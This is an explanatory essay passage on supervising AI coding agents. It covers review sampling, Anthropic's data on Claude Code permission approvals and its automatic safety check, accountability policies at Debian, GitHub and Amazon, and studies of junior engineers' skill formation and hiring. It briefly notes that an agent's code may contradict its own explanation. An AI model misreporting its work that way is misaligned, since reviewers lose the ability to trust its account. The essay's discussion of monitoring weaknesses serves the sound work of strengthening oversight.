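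Reviewers who are bad at spotting faults will reach the target quickly even though the work still contains them. A team can guard against this by occasionally planting a known fault and seeing whether the reviewer finds it.

The size of the sample determines how much damage a sudden decline can do. If the team reads a share *s* of the changes and finds a share *d* of the mistakes in them, it catches each faulty change with probability *s* × *d*, and an average of 1/(*s* × *d*) − 1 faulty changes get through before it catches one. Reading a quarter of the changes and finding 60% of the mistakes lets through an average of 5.7, however high the new error rate is. The team can probably accept six faulty renamings, which would cost about $6,000. Six payment faults would cost around $30,000, so there is good reason to keep reading every payment change.

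Managers rarely collect 150 results before trusting a junior with payments, because they also learn from talking to the junior. A junior who can explain why a retry must reuse its key, and who asks unprompted whether refunds have the same problem, has given better evidence than another ten clean changes would. A good explanation from an agent is weaker evidence, because the agent's code may do the opposite of what it explained.

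### How users' habits change

Anthropic has published data on how closely people supervise Claude Code. When Anthropic collected the data, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without asking in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is plausible and resembles how a manager supervises a junior who is doing well. But users interrupt only when they notice something, and the data don't measure how many mistakes they missed.

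Approving each step is a weak check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to do a coding task and, partway through, replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% once testers had answered 50 or more requests.

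An automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. People caught only six of the commands it missed, so using both would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automatic check the default. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so engineers at work may do better. Even so, a fall from 17% to 5% within a session is what we would expect from anyone answering dozens of nearly identical questions.

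The same users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans. Plans arrive less often than permission requests and are easier to disagree with because they describe what the agent intends to do. People would therefore probably do better to focus on plans, finished changes and the few actions that can't be undone. In Anthropic's sample of about a million agent actions, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions a day would need a person's approval for about eight.

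If the automatic check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Who answers for a mistake

A junior who causes double charges has to explain the mistake to colleagues, and may lose their trust or even the job. An agent has nothing comparable to lose, and the shop can't make it apologise to customers or pay them back. Somebody else has to take responsibility for its mistakes, preferably the person who could have refused the change.

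Debian, the large volunteer project behind a free operating system, adopted this principle in August 2026. Smith (2026) reports in *Debian's AI Vote Bets on Accountability Instead of a Ban* that developers chose among eight proposals and rejected an outright ban on AI. Contributors don't have to disclose AI use, but they must review, test and correct the output before submitting it. Large automated contributions need discussion in advance and someone accountable for the results. Only about 130 of roughly 1,000 eligible developers voted. *Human Responsible* (AI Contribution Policies, 2026), a model policy for smaller projects, goes further and bars code that the contributor can't explain line by line.

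Product features can also remove human checks. In September 2026, GitHub began allowing its Copilot agent to approve pull requests as well as comment on them, according to *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests* (Smith, 2026). If a team counts Copilot's approval as the required one, a change can reach customers without any person accepting responsibility for it.

Someone can accept responsibility for code without reading every line. Robert C. Martin, who wrote a well-known book on clean code, announced in July that he reads none of the code his agents write and relies on a large set of tests and other constraints. In *Releasing AI-generated software*, Seemann (2026) first wondered how anyone could then know the code was correct, but admits that reading code never caught every mistake either. Someone who approves code they haven't read is vouching for the tests, so they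 should be able to say what those tests would miss.

The best-known sign-off rule of 2026 is one that Amazon reportedly introduced for AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers, though Amazon denies introducing it. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) traces the reports to four serious incidents on Amazon's shopping site in one week, including a six-hour failure that stopped customers from checking out or seeing prices. According to the Financial Times, an internal document listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents going back months, but someone deleted that reference before the meeting about them. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

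Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. If so, the reported rule would not have prevented even the incident that involved AI tools, because the engineer acted on bad advice rather than submitting bad code. Amazon blames its systems for letting one engineer's error spread so far. Limiting how much of the site a single change can affect would help whether the error came from an agent, a junior engineer or a senior engineer.

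Requiring a senior engineer's approval also takes up their time and attention. If they have to approve 60 changes a week on top of other work, they may start approving them as automatically as people click through permission prompts. The team would then know who was responsible for each approval, but the changes wouldn't be checked any better.

### What juniors learn when they work with AI

All these arrangements need people who can recognise a wrong answer. Engineers have traditionally learned to do this by writing code, breaking it and finding out why, but juniors now often hand that work to AI.

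Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial with 52 engineers, most of them junior, who had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. One group could ask an AI assistant for help, including the complete answer, and the other worked without it. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, which published the study, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished the programming task about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance.

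The way people used the assistant mattered a great deal.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Let it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then let it write everything | 4 | 35% |
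| Had it find and fix errors | 4 | 24% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 69% on the quiz, roughly the same as those who worked without AI. The other twelve averaged about 33%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the engineers who asked good questions may have been stronger already. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it doesn't show what people would know a year later.

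*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), another trial, asked programming students to recall a line from the code they had just submitted, and tested them again after 48 hours. In the first test, 85% of the 26 who had worked without AI recalled a line accurately, compared with 48% of the 29 who had used it. After 48 hours the figures were 65% and 45%, and 41% of the AI group couldn't recall any line. Someone who can't recall their own code will struggle to explain it to a reviewer, though remembering a line isn't the same as understanding it.

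Research outside the workplace mostly suggests that the risk to skill comes from letting AI replace practice. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Signs of reliance on AI predicted smaller skill gains among those who seemed to use it instead of practising, but not among those who used it alongside practice. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Participants chose whether to ask for help, so some of that gap may have existed from the start.

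### Fewer places for juniors

Juniors can't learn on the job if they aren't hired. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior positions make up a shrinking share of the company's technical hiring, and that hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement. Juniors fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and from 21% of technical staff to 14% (Token Runner, *The Missing Junior*, 2026). In an internal Anthropic survey in April, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI (华尔街见闻, *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*).

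Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in an interview quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* that the company is hiring more people with long experience "because the returns on intuition are much greater than before".

That headline exaggerates. Anthropic roughly tripled in size in a year. If its technical staff grew at the same rate, the number of juniors would have risen from 21 to about 42 for every 100 people it once had. Anthropic also sells the product it credits for the shift, which is a reason to be wary of its explanation. Researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the report and its framing ahead of an expected stock market listing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026).

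The wider market for junior developers has shrunk too. *A proposal* (2026), an essay on hiring juniors, cites Stanford research that found employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak. The decline began before agents could do much of a junior's work, so AI is unlikely to be the only cause. Whatever the cause, a company that relies on other firms to train its future reviewers takes a risk if those firms are doing the same.

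### Whether AI can teach the people who check it

Using AI doesn't have to weaken juniors' skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews some trials in which AI improved people's skills and others in which it weakened them. In one trial of 211 people, access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had asked for finished text lost their advantage without the assistant.

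The design of the tool also matters. In a trial with about 1,000 secondary-school students, an ordinary chatbot raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered marks by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and had no detectable effect on the exam.

Checking AI's work could be good training because it requires reading code and finding errors, the skills that AI users in Shen and Tamkin's trial had the most trouble with. None of these studies tested this directly. The worst scores in the trial came from people who had the AI do the debugging, which suggests that juniors learn from checking only if they do it themselves.

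A manager could have the junior write the lost-confirmation test and predict, before running it, how many charges the agent's version will produce. On other tasks, the junior could write the code and the AI could comment on it. The planted faults used to check whether reviewers are paying attention can also track a junior's progress. If a junior finds two of ten in the spring and seven of ten by the autumn, the team has good evidence that it can start relying on that person's reviews.
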